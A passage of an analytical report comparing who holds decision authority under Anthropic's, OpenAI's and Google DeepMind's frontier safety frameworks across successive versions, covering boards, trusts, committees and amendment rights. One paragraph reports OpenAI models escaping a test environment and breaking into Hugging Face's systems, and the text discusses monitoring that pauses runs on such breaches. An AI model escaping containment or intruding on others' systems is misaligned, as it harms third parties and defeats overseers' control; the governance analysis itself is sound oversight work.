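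| External review of risk reports | No such reports; company may consult experts | Company selects reviewers after consulting board and trust | Trust may request a review and must approve the reviewers; company consults board |
| Amending the policy | Chief executive and RSO propose; board approves "in consultation with" the trust | Same | Same |

The last row is the most stable, so the two people with the most decision authority proposed every later change in the table. However, version 3.0 lets Anthropic publish amendments on the day they take effect, whereas version 2.2 required it to publish them beforehand.

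### The reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic presents version 3.0 as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. But once a company can justify a release by pointing to its competitors, its executives have an argument for almost any release, so it makes sense to ask people one step removed to approve it. This reasoning does not explain why the board and the trust should hear about ordinary decisions later than before. The policy's introduction gives no reason either, and describes the governance commitments as "similar to those in our previous RSP".

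In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. They refer readers to Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, for the detailed reasoning.

The problem is that the person who makes the capability determination stands to lose a lot from delay (D in the earlier formula). Anthropic could have given the determination to someone who would not bear that loss, such as the trust or an outside evaluator. Instead, it left the determination where it was and reduced what the company commits to when a model crosses a threshold. Executives may well report dangerous capabilities more frankly as a result, but a frank report now does less to hold back the model.

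Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive, partly because they value the new reports. They are more critical of how much Anthropic judges itself. The company sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and the policy requires independent review only under narrow conditions. They suggest that the policy could have required "board sign-off before deploying models above a certain capability level", which they consider a relatively small burden. This rule would cover many more decisions than the marginal-risk veto, and it would not depend on how executives describe their own reasoning.

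Their comparison of the old and new texts lists six changes, covering the pause commitment, the safety levels, the split between company plans and industry recommendations, future security, the AI research threshold and the risk categories. None concerns who makes decisions. They describe the new veto elsewhere, but say it applies whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, which is broader than the policy's "major role" standard. They do not mention that notice to the board and the trust moved from before a decision to after it. They may have noticed this change and thought it minor, since neither body could refuse in ordinary cases under either version. Even so, a busier reviewer could easily overlook a change that two specialists did not mention in a close comparison.

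### Versions 3.2 and 3.3 side by side

Version 3.2, effective April 29, gave the trust new powers, and version 3.3, effective May 26, revised the weapons threshold. Together, the two changes come close to a natural experiment in which kinds of revision different screening questions detect.

Before version 3.2, the trust could not trigger an external review on its own. Anthropic had to commission one when a Risk Report covered a "highly capable" model and was "significantly redacted". The trust, the RSO, the chief executive and the board could each declare the second condition met, but the trust could not declare the first. Since version 3.2, the trust can request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, whether or not either condition is met. It must also approve the choice of reviewers, while the board is still only consulted.

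The new power concerns information more than control. Under the text in effect since July, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. In ordinary cases, the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report by then, so a critical review would mostly affect the next decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later.

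When marginal risk plays a major role, however, the trust has to approve the report and could presumably withhold approval until the reviewers had finished. Five trustees with a veto but no independent evidence would probably defer to Anthropic's staff, much as the overloaded superior does in Aghion and Tirole's model. Access to their own reviewers could make the veto effective, but that depends on finding reviewers who are competent and independent, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this kind of work.

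The trust's regular briefings cover model training, capability tests, protections and risk analyses. Frequent briefings would restore some of the advance notice the trust lost in February. The requirement to brief the trust does not extend to the board.

The May revision changed both the kind of help a model must provide to cross the threshold and the damage the resulting weapons must be able to do. Under version 3.1, a model crossed it by significantly helping threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to produce weapons that could do damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must be able to substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of the few hundred or so leading specialists. The potential damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.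 A model could help produce weapons that meet this lower damage requirement and still be unable to replace such a specialist, so it is difficult to say whether the threshold became stricter overall.

Comparing version 3.1 with version 3.4 supports the view that the April revision (version 3.2) did not change the thresholds and that the May revision (version 3.3) did not change decision authority. Apart from a renamed category for misaligned AI systems, the thresholds differ in two places. Anthropic's log assigns the chemical and biological change to version 3.3 and a change to the AI research threshold to version 3.4, which leaves none for version 3.2. The changes to the rights of the trust, the reviewers and the staff all match log entries for versions 3.2 or 3.4. This assumes that Anthropic assigned its edits to the right versions.

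The May revision also changed when Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model between Risk Reports. This could be called a small shift in authority if the public is counted as having a right to be informed, but it did not affect anyone's right to recommend, make, block or reverse a decision.

Screening revisions for changes to the wording of thresholds would have flagged only version 3.3, while screening for changes to decision authority would have flagged only version 3.2. Missing version 3.2 would have done little harm, because it strengthened outside scrutiny, but a check of threshold wording would also miss a revision that took away the rights version 3.2 gave the trust.

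### Smaller edits in versions 3.1 and 3.4

Version 3.1, effective April 2, is a harder case because Anthropic regarded it as mostly clarification. Its public updates page describes two minor updates, one to the definition of the AI research threshold and one confirming that Anthropic remained free to pause, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. The change log inside the policy lists a third item, concerning the use of internal feedback on Risk Reports. The policy had referred to "separate internal reviewers", and the new version instead promises that Anthropic will "solicit comprehensive internal feedback".

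The new wording no longer requires a report's reviewers to be separate from its drafters. Perhaps nothing changed in practice, and the reviewers could only make recommendations anyway. Still, a screening question that relied on the public summary would not have revealed the edit.

Version 3.4, effective July 8, changed a threshold and also changed who is guaranteed access to unredacted Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance had access. Anthropic now guarantees it to at least 200 employees and gives everyone else with regular clearance a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information was sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grew. That is plausible, but the policy also relies on employees who have seen the unredacted text to object if the public version omits too much, and fewer employees may now be able to do so. In the same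 revision, Anthropic required itself to disclose every redaction in the public version, which gives outsiders slightly more information.

The change to the AI research threshold had a less obvious effect on authority. Under version 3.1, a model could meet the threshold if AI progress doubled compared with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 added a comparison with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had observed without such help. It also requires that the continuing trend seem "likely" to lead to further acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". Both edits make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic uses the same threshold to define a "highly capable" model, and that definition helps determine when external review is mandatory. The edits therefore reduced the number of situations in which outside reviewers must see a report,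 without changing the section on external review. The trust can still ask for a review when one is no longer mandatory, but only because of the power it gained in April.

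## OpenAI's framework texts, 2023 to 2026

Under both versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The rights around that decision have changed considerably, and they are harder to trace than Anthropic's because OpenAI has put some of them in a press announcement, a second framework and agreements with two state attorneys general.

### The beta version

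OpenAI (2023) published the first Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, and labeled it a beta. The Preparedness team, a research group, ran the evaluations and kept a Scorecard of model risk in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), with members from across the company, assessed the cases that the team sent it. The SAG's chair then forwarded each case, with a draft of possible next steps, to the leadership (the chief executive or a designee), which made the decision. The board of directors could reverse that decision or order a different course.

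The Preparedness team was at the start of this chain, but its monthly report on risks and possible protective measures went directly to the board as well as to the SAG and the leadership. The board therefore did not hear about risks only through the executives whose decisions it might have to reverse. The team could also ask the SAG for an urgent review. Like any other team, it could propose a change to the framework by submitting new wording with the evidence for and against it.

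The board had other ways to stay informed. OpenAI promised to send it documentation unprompted, and the SAG chair had to share each case with it. The board could ask for an independent audit of the evaluations, and the leadership consulted it before appointing SAG members. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, all this made it easier for the board to learn enough to use its right to reverse. But the leadership and the SAG chair could change how often the monthly report came out, which gave the people the board supervised some control over what it knew.

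The beta also limited what the leadership could decide. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk score, with safeguards in place, was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower. It is unclear who made the final decision on the score. The Preparedness team was responsible for updating the Scorecard, but the framework listed Scorecard changes among the things the SAG chair might ask the leadership to approve. If every change needed that approval, the chief executive controlled the capability determination as well as the release.

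### The Safety and Security Committee becomes independent

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. On September 16, 2024, OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, and Altman would no longer be a member. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, it would have the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

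Altman's departure from the committee separated the person who makes the deployment decision from the body that checks it, as Fama and Jensen describe. The authority to delay a launch was also more useful than a right to reverse the decision, at least if reversal would come only after the launch. But OpenAI announced this change without writing it into the beta framework, which stayed in force for another seven months and mentioned only the board as a whole.

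### Version 2

OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 on April 15, 2025. The SAG gained the most authority from the revision. It now determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and assesses whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. It approves the threat models, OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, which are the basis for its thresholds. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes "the final determination". This power could matter a great deal, because a model outside the framework needs no capability report, safeguards report or recommendation.

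Appendix B, which describes how OpenAI makes decisions under the framework, limits these gains. It says the leadership makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk. The SAG's recommendations don't bind the chief executive, but it is unclear whether its determinations do. If the SAG determines that a model has reached the High threshold and the chief executive disagrees, the main text leaves the determination to the SAG, but Appendix B gives every final decision to the leadership. OpenAI does not explain which prevails.

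The Preparedness team lost all its formal rights in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Version 2 requires a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report but does not specify who writes them. It requires no monthly report to the board and gives no named team the right to propose amendments. The team therefore had no role in the framework in force during the 2026 dispute, covered by Constantin, over whether OpenAI had disbanded it.

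The SSC gained the right to see how the process works, review decisions and require reports from the leadership, but the board kept the right to reverse decisions. The directors who know most about a case may therefore have to persuade their colleagues before a decision is reversed. OpenAI also dropped its promises to send documentation without being asked and to consult the board on appointments to the SAG. The SSC can still demand any report it needs, but a director who has never heard of a worrying test result is unlikely to ask for it. The company may well have kept sending the documents, since it had promised in 2024 to brief the committee on major releases.

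Outsiders and ordinary employees lost some access too. Under the beta, independent third parties would audit the Scorecard evaluations. Under version 2, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides a model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Employees could see reports and decisions under the beta, with some redactions, but under version 2 they may request a summary.

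OpenAI also replaced a maximum score with a judgment about safeguards. Under the beta, staff scored a model by repeating the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" in the version 2 change log, and the criticism is plausible, since a model that refuses every test question will score low even if a determined attacker could get around the refusals. Under version 2, the SAG and the leadership instead judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is probably a better question, but it gives the decision-makers more discretion than a maximum score did.

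OpenAI also moved authority by narrowing the framework's scope. The beta gave persuasion its own risk levels, but OpenAI removed persuasion from version 2 and now handles it through usage policies and its specification for model behavior. This change ended the SAG's formal say over a model whose only serious danger was its ability to persuade people, without requiring an edit to the group's list of powers.

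Version 2 lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. This method works well if OpenAI applies its own conditions honestly, but it does not require anyone else to agree. Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in 2026, when it began to require approval from its board and trust for decisions that rest in major part on marginal risk. That approach works well if the approvers are independent and well informed.

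The change log for version 2 has twelve items, and OpenAI put the changes to authority under the last one, "Clarify the governance process". That item describes the SAG's role but does not mention the Preparedness team, the monthly report or the board's loss of its right to be consulted.

Someone screening version 2 for changes to threshold wording would still have flagged it, because OpenAI rewrote the thresholds in the same revision. For example, one condition for Critical cyber capability in the beta required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", while in version 2 "many hardened real-world critical systems" is enough. But a reviewer who opened the document because of its thresholds might have spent the whole review on them. Only a line-by-line comparison of the two governance sections shows that OpenAI dropped the monthly report.

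### The agreements with two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit that had controlled the business became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after obtaining 20 concessions, recorded in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update by staff of the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, covers both documents paragraph by paragraph.

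The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is reportedly now a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It oversees the corporation's safety and security practices, has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on these matters, and can require protective measures up to halting a release. Its chair may not sit on the corporation's board but can observe its meetings. When the corporation's directors make safety and security decisions, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

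The rule on directors' duties is an unusually direct attempt to change the probability of danger at which a decider would hold a model back. If directors ignore lost sales, they count a smaller loss from delay (D in the earlier formula) and should hold a model back at a lower probability. But the rule applies to directors, and it is less clear how far it binds an executive to whom the chief executive has delegated a decision.

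The SSC gained new powers, whereas the edit to Heron's framework took away a committee's right to block releases. Version 2 predates the agreements by six months, and OpenAI did not amend it to match them. The September 2024 announcement had already given the committee more authority than Appendix B did, but the agreements made its authority a commitment to two state governments.

No screening question would have caught this shift, because nobody proposed a revision. Although the shift strengthened oversight, the mismatch could have practical consequences. An employee worried about a launch who read Appendix B would learn that the SSC can require reports, but not that it can stop the launch.

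It is also unclear which board can now reverse decisions. Appendix B gives that right to the "OpenAI Board of Directors", but since the restructuring the Foundation and the corporation have had separate boards. Not For Private Gain reports that nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the corporation's board in September 2026, so the distinction probably makes little difference for now. It will matter more if the boards come to share fewer directors, as the attorneys general evidently intended. They required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least one director besides the SSC's chair who does not sit on the corporation's board.

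The exact form of the SSC's power is not public. OpenAI has not released the contract that contains the approval right, the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, or its definition of "safety and security". If the committee does nothing, a major release stops if it needs the committee's approval but goes ahead if the committee can only order a halt. The difference would matter for part-time directors with many other demands on them. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested delays twice, which shows that it has some influence but is consistent with either arrangement.

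Not For Private Gain lists six actions that need the Foundation's written approval, such as changing the corporation's mission or amending its governance guidelines. The list does not name the Preparedness Framework. An amendment to the framework might count as a change to the governance guidelines or as a safety and security action that the SSC must approve. If it counts as neither, the chief executive could amend the framework after hearing the SAG's recommendation.

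### Two frameworks in force

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations under California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement on May 28, 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

The highest risk tier in the new document repeats version 2's Critical thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons almost word for word. This allows a rare comparison, because the company describes the same dangerous abilities in both texts but gives different accounts of who decides.

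| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability determination | SAG determines whether a model has crossed a threshold | "Holistic judgment", with no named decider |
| Safeguard determination | SAG assesses and recommends; leadership approves or rejects | OpenAI documents why the risk is acceptable, "informed by" the SAG and outside experts |
| Deployment decision | Chief executive or designee | No named decider |
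| Oversight of decisions | SSC reviews and can require reports; board may reverse | Board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, for EU purposes |
| Proposing an amendment | Not specified | SAG, five named officers or executive leadership |
| Handling an amendment | SAG reviews and recommends | Legal department runs the process and determines which updates are required |
| Approving an amendment | Chief executive or designee | Not specified; SSC and Irish board receive material updates "for oversight" |

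The entry on safeguards depends partly on how one phrase is read. OpenAI bases its written justification on recommendations from the SAG "and external experts, as available and appropriate". If "as available and appropriate" applies only to the experts, the SAG always contributes, but if it applies to both, OpenAI could write the justification without the SAG. That would be a smaller change than it seems, since the leadership can already act without the SAG under version 2. However, version 2 makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope, so skipping the group would be a visible exception.

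It makes sense for the legal department to be in charge of updating a document that exists to satisfy regulators, because lawyers are best placed to notice when a statute changes. But they may also have a reason to prefer vague language about authority. Under California law, OpenAI faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its own published framework. The company can break a commitment about who makes a decision only if the framework names a group to make it.

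On paper, the SSC has less power over framework updates than over releases. OpenAI must present material updates to the committee, but does not commit to doing so before they take effect. It publishes its changes and reasons within 30 days of an update. The section titled "Update and approval process" does not say who approves an update or who decides whether one is material, though the decision on materiality presumably falls to the legal department as well. The October 2025 agreements may allow the committee to stop an update, but the framework does not mention this.

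Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The commitments it identifies as missing include the duty to stop developing a model at the Critical level and the SAG's responsibility for threat models, capability determinations and safeguard determinations. It also argues that the weaker text casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the omitted provisions.

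This is too strong as a claim about who decides today. The May document's section on responsibilities ends by referring readers to Appendix B for "additional detail about our deployment governance", a reference that Not For Private Gain's comparison does not mention. Under Appendix B, the SAG still assesses capabilities and remaining risk for each deployment, the leadership still decides, and the SSC can still review, and nothing in the May document removes those rights.

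The criticism is more convincing as a claim about what regulators could enforce. It is unclear whether regulators would treat Appendix B as part of the framework that OpenAI must follow or only as background reading. The appendix also omits the SAG's rights to approve threat models and to make the final decision on coverage. These rights appear only in the main text of version 2, which the new document does not refer to on these points.

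Appendix B also covers only deployments within the scope of the Preparedness Framework, which is narrower than that of the Frontier Governance Framework. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. If manipulation were a model's only serious risk, neither document would clearly identify who decides whether to release it.

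The reference to Appendix B is also weak because it does not specify a version. Suppose OpenAI amended Appendix B so that a product executive, instead of the SAG, assessed safeguards. This would change the decision-maker under the Frontier Governance Framework without changing that framework's text. The legal department would not have to run its update process, and OpenAI would not have to present the change to the SSC or publish its reasons within 30 days. Someone who screened only edits to the legally binding document would miss the change, so a screening question about authority has to cover any document a framework refers to.

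### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reported that the company thought the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fit the systems it was building. OpenAI made the announcement because its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

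OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new measures for monitoring, alignment and security, which the company plans to combine in the revised framework. It does not mention the SAG, the SSC or the board, or explain who would make decisions under the revised framework. OpenAI intends to involve outside organizations but does not commit to giving them specific rights.

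The announcement does describe one new decision authority. When the monitoring system detects that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Working-level staff can therefore stop a training run without confirming a violation or waiting for the SAG or the chief executive. Version 2 has only a fast track for emergencies, in which the SAG urgently processes a report and its chair coordinates with the leadership.

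This is a sensible design for an emergency, since a pause usually does less harm than a model escaping onto the internet. But the announcement doesn't specify whether one team can order a pause if the others disagree, or who may restart the run. As with the SSC's powers, OpenAI put this authority into effect before adding it to the Preparedness Framework.

On September 28, OpenAI wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", referring to safety documentation for training runs. That framework may or may not be the new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published that rewrite by early December 2026, so Version 2 is still the current text, and outsiders do not yet know who will make decisions under its replacement.

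The delay has already affected a major decision. OpenAI had no safeguard standards for Critical models when it wrote version 2, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. If a model reached it sooner, OpenAI was supposed to halt the model's further development until it had specified those standards. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising its protections "at the moment of need".

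OpenAI had first responded to the risk by pausing parts of Astra's training and strengthening its safeguards. But without an updated framework, it had to decide what protection a Critical model needs while deciding whether Astra had that protection. People who want to release a particular model are more likely to choose a standard that it meets.

If OpenAI follows version 2's procedure, the chief executive or a designee will approve the rewrite. Version 2 does not require OpenAI to show the SSC the new text, although it must present material updates of the Frontier Governance Framework to the SSC. Whether the SSC can block the rewrite depends on the unpublished terms of its approval right.

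## Google DeepMind and other developers: named, unnamed and delegated deciders

OpenAI's documents differ on who decides, but they name the parties. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, published between May 2024 and April 2026. Only version 2.0 names any body that makes decisions under the framework.

### When the names disappeared

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) attributes every decision to "we". The company described this version as a pilot that it aimed to implement by early 2025, so the lack of a chain of command is not very surprising. The company was still exploring when to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" to a model's test results.

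Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) has a short governance section. The company calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert threshold below each one. When a model reached an alert threshold, the company would draw up a response plan for "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve. The company gave three examples: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can at least match people at most cognitive tasks.) The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework.

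Google DeepMind introduced the councils' names with "such as" and linked them with "and/or", so approval by any one of the three, or by another body, would have satisfied the text. The examples also applied only to response plans. A plan could put a release on hold, but releasing a model that had reached a Critical Capability Level was a separate decision. Google DeepMind could make such a model generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" found its safety case adequate, meaning a structured argument that the company had reduced the model's severe risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind gave no examples of who would make this decision, even though it probably matters more to the public than approval of a response plan.

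Two months later, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) described two of the councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, led the AGI Safety Council, which made recommendations on safety measures. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluated projects against Google's AI principles and advised research and product teams. Recommending and advising are weaker powers than approving. Both accounts could be true, since a council might approve response plans and only advise on everything else, but a reader of the later one alone would not know that either council could stop anything.

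Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published on September 22, no longer names the deciders. The company removed the whole governance section, including the AGI Safety Council's periodic review. It still writes response plans, but the framework no longer requires anyone to approve them. Release still requires approval, but now from "the appropriate governance function" instead of a "corporate governance body". The new wording could mean a department or a single manager, whereas a body is presumably a committee.

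In the same revision that made its unnamed decider harder to identify, Google DeepMind gave that decider more authority. Version 2.0 required the decider's approval only before general availability, whereas version 3.0 requires it before any external deployment of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level for misuse or AI research. For the AI research levels, the decider must also approve large-scale internal use.

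Outsiders could notice these changes only by comparing the two texts. The version history in 3.0 gives only the dates of earlier versions. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) highlighted sharper threshold definitions and a more detailed account of risk assessment.

The table shows who holds the main rights in each version.

| Right | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
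|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability determination | "We" | "We" | "We" | "We"; unnamed function may waive the assessment for low-risk releases |
| Approving a response plan | Nobody specified | Bodies "such as" three named councils | Nobody specified | Nobody specified |
| Judging safeguards before release | Nobody specified | Unnamed "corporate governance body" | Unnamed "governance function" | Unnamed "governance function" |
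| Reviewing implementation | Nobody specified | AGI Safety Council | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" |
| Reviewing changes to the framework | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" |

### Stricter rules in version 3.1

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is stricter than version 3.0 in several ways. Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to understand the setting it operates in and get around basic oversight. Google also raised the recommended security standard for its three misuse thresholds, adding protection against insiders and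 well-resourced non-state groups. It turned its approach to misaligned models, which version 3.0 had presented as "illustrative only", into a process with periodic risk assessments.

A smaller edit may matter as much. In version 3.1, Google deleted the words "for example" that version 3.0 had put before its conditions for accepting the risk from a dangerous model. The conditions now look like requirements.

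Another edit gives Google more discretion. Version 3.0 required a further risk assessment if an updated model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Google explained that such changes might undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 makes this explanation a second condition, so Google reassesses an updated model only if it also believes the improvement could materially undermine those reasons. The framework does not identify who makes that judgment, which must come before the full assessment.

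The governance function also has more to decide. It must now accept the remaining risk before Google releases a model that has reached only a Tracked Capability Level. It can also waive the capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a threshold. Such limited deployments could become fairly common as developers stage their releases. In September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and gave only restricted access, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Whether a restricted release is low-risk is also a matter of judgment, and depends on how many outsiders get access and who they are.

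If Google's assessment indicates that a model is below every threshold, the framework treats the model's risk as acceptable and requires no safety case review, so the case never reaches the governance function. The people who determine whether a model has reached a threshold can therefore settle the question of release by finding that it has not. Google has not named these people in any version of the framework, including the one that named the three councils.

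### Two accounts of who can stop a release

Google restored a governance section in version 3.1, but it is only three sentences long. It describes the company's internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and its responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The section also mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, but does not name any person, role or committee.

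In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member giving a personal view considered the revision a meaningful improvement overall but found this section short on detail. The reviewer objected that Google does not assign particular decisions to anyone, describe its escalation procedures, explain how it settles internal disagreements or identify anyone with the power to block a deployment. The reviewer was also tentatively pleased that Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, had not written a separate framework for regulators. Google therefore avoids OpenAI's problem of having two documents that describe the same decision differently.

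Google had given a partial answer two months earlier, in its February *Progress Report* (2026). The company explained that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews model launches and "approves model releases". Other forums and expert reviews handle the many products that Google builds on its models. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, can only offer recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities.

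This weakens the suspicion that Google is trying to keep its decision-makers secret. The Launch Review forum may well be the framework's "appropriate governance function", but Google does not say that it is. A launch forum has to consider everything from child safety to privacy, and someone else might rule on severe risks before a model reaches it.

The progress report also does not identify the forum's members or chair, or anyone who can overrule it. If the managers responsible for a launch sit on the forum, the same people may both propose and approve a release, an arrangement Fama and Jensen warn against. If the forum consists mainly of safety staff, the two roles may be well separated.

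Google does not mention the three councils in the report's passage on governance forums. It may have abolished them, given their work to the Launch Review forum, or left them out to keep the passage short.

### Whether removing a name moves authority

Suppose Heron's developer revises its framework to say that "the appropriate governance function", rather than "the safety board", approves releases. The new wording could mean at least three things: the safety board still approves releases, a launch committee chaired by the head of product now does, or an executive now picks a committee for each release.

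The new wording is the same in all three cases, so an outsider would need internal records, such as committee charters or minutes, to tell them apart. Which models the developer releases would be weak evidence, since a launch committee and a safety board might disagree only about the few models between their cutoffs.

Even if the safety board still decides, removing its name from the framework hides its authority and changes who can replace it. While the framework named the board, the developer had to amend the framework to give the decision to anyone else, and the change would have appeared in the published text. After the edit, whoever controls internal assignments can use a memo to replace the board. The edit therefore gives them part of the right to amend the framework.

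This applies to Google too, though less strongly, because version 2.0 named the councils only as examples, so Google could have used another body without amending the text. But dropping approval of response plans, or taking the implementation review away from the AGI Safety Council, would have departed from what Google had published. Under version 3.1, corporate governance bodies review changes to the framework, but they are not required to review a decision to assign the governance function to someone else.

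Choosing a decider separately for each release carries the greatest risk. Suppose Heron's developer has three committees, which would hold back a model if the probability that it has crossed a threshold exceeds 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 respectively. If tests put the probability for Heron at 0.20, the first two committees would hold it back and the third would release it. An executive who knows how each committee tends to decide, and chooses one after seeing the test results, can determine the outcome whenever the probability is between 0.10 and 0.25, even if the committee that approves the release is sincere.

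Letting the launch team take a rejected model to another committee would be worse. If each of the three committees wrongly approves a dangerous model 20% of the time, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Sah and Stiglitz describe the same effect in organizations where one approval is enough. There is no evidence that Google chooses committees in this way. But both the word "appropriate" and the "and/or" in version 2.0 would allow it, so a list of examples offers much less protection than one named body.

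Naming the decision-maker also helps employees and journalists check who approved a decision. After February 2025, they could ask whether the AGI Safety Council had approved the response plan for a particular model, and a council member would have known the answer. If Google said today that the appropriate function had accepted the risk, they would have no obvious person to ask next.

### The case for leaving names out

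Developers have respectable reasons not to name deciders in a published framework. Large companies reorganize often, and a framework that names every committee soon goes out of date. An outdated name may be worse than none, because an employee with an urgent concern could take it to a committee that no longer meets. Google might also worry that outsiders would pressure the people it named.

Google's recent history supports the practical argument, because a detailed framework might have needed an amendment after each of three changes. In 2024, the company moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built and ...", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of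 roughly 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs organization, closer to its lobbying and public policy work. That same month, Demis Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

But outsiders most need to know who decides during a reorganization. DIGITIMES reported concerns inside Google that the move could reduce the responsibility team's independence and its ability to identify risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported similar fears about the team's access. These fears are plausible. People who depend on others for access to a model will usually know less about it, and in Aghion and Tirole's account, real authority depends on having information.

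The move also shifted formal authority only if the team already had some, and Version 3.1 does not make clear whether it did. If the team's leaders were part of the governance function, a group responsible for lobbying may now have a say over releases. If they only supplied test results, the function's formal rights did not change.

The same problem affects the change of chief executive. Putting a new person in a role does not by itself shift authority, but readers can apply that distinction only if they know which decisions the role carries the right to make. Google has not stated in any version of the framework whether Google DeepMind's chief executive can approve, block or reverse a release.

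A company could use a general title in its framework and publish a dated list of the people or committees that hold it. American nuclear plants are similarly allowed to use generic job titles if they record the actual positions elsewhere. With such a list, Google could reorganize without amending its thresholds or procedures, and outsiders could still see that the decider had changed.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

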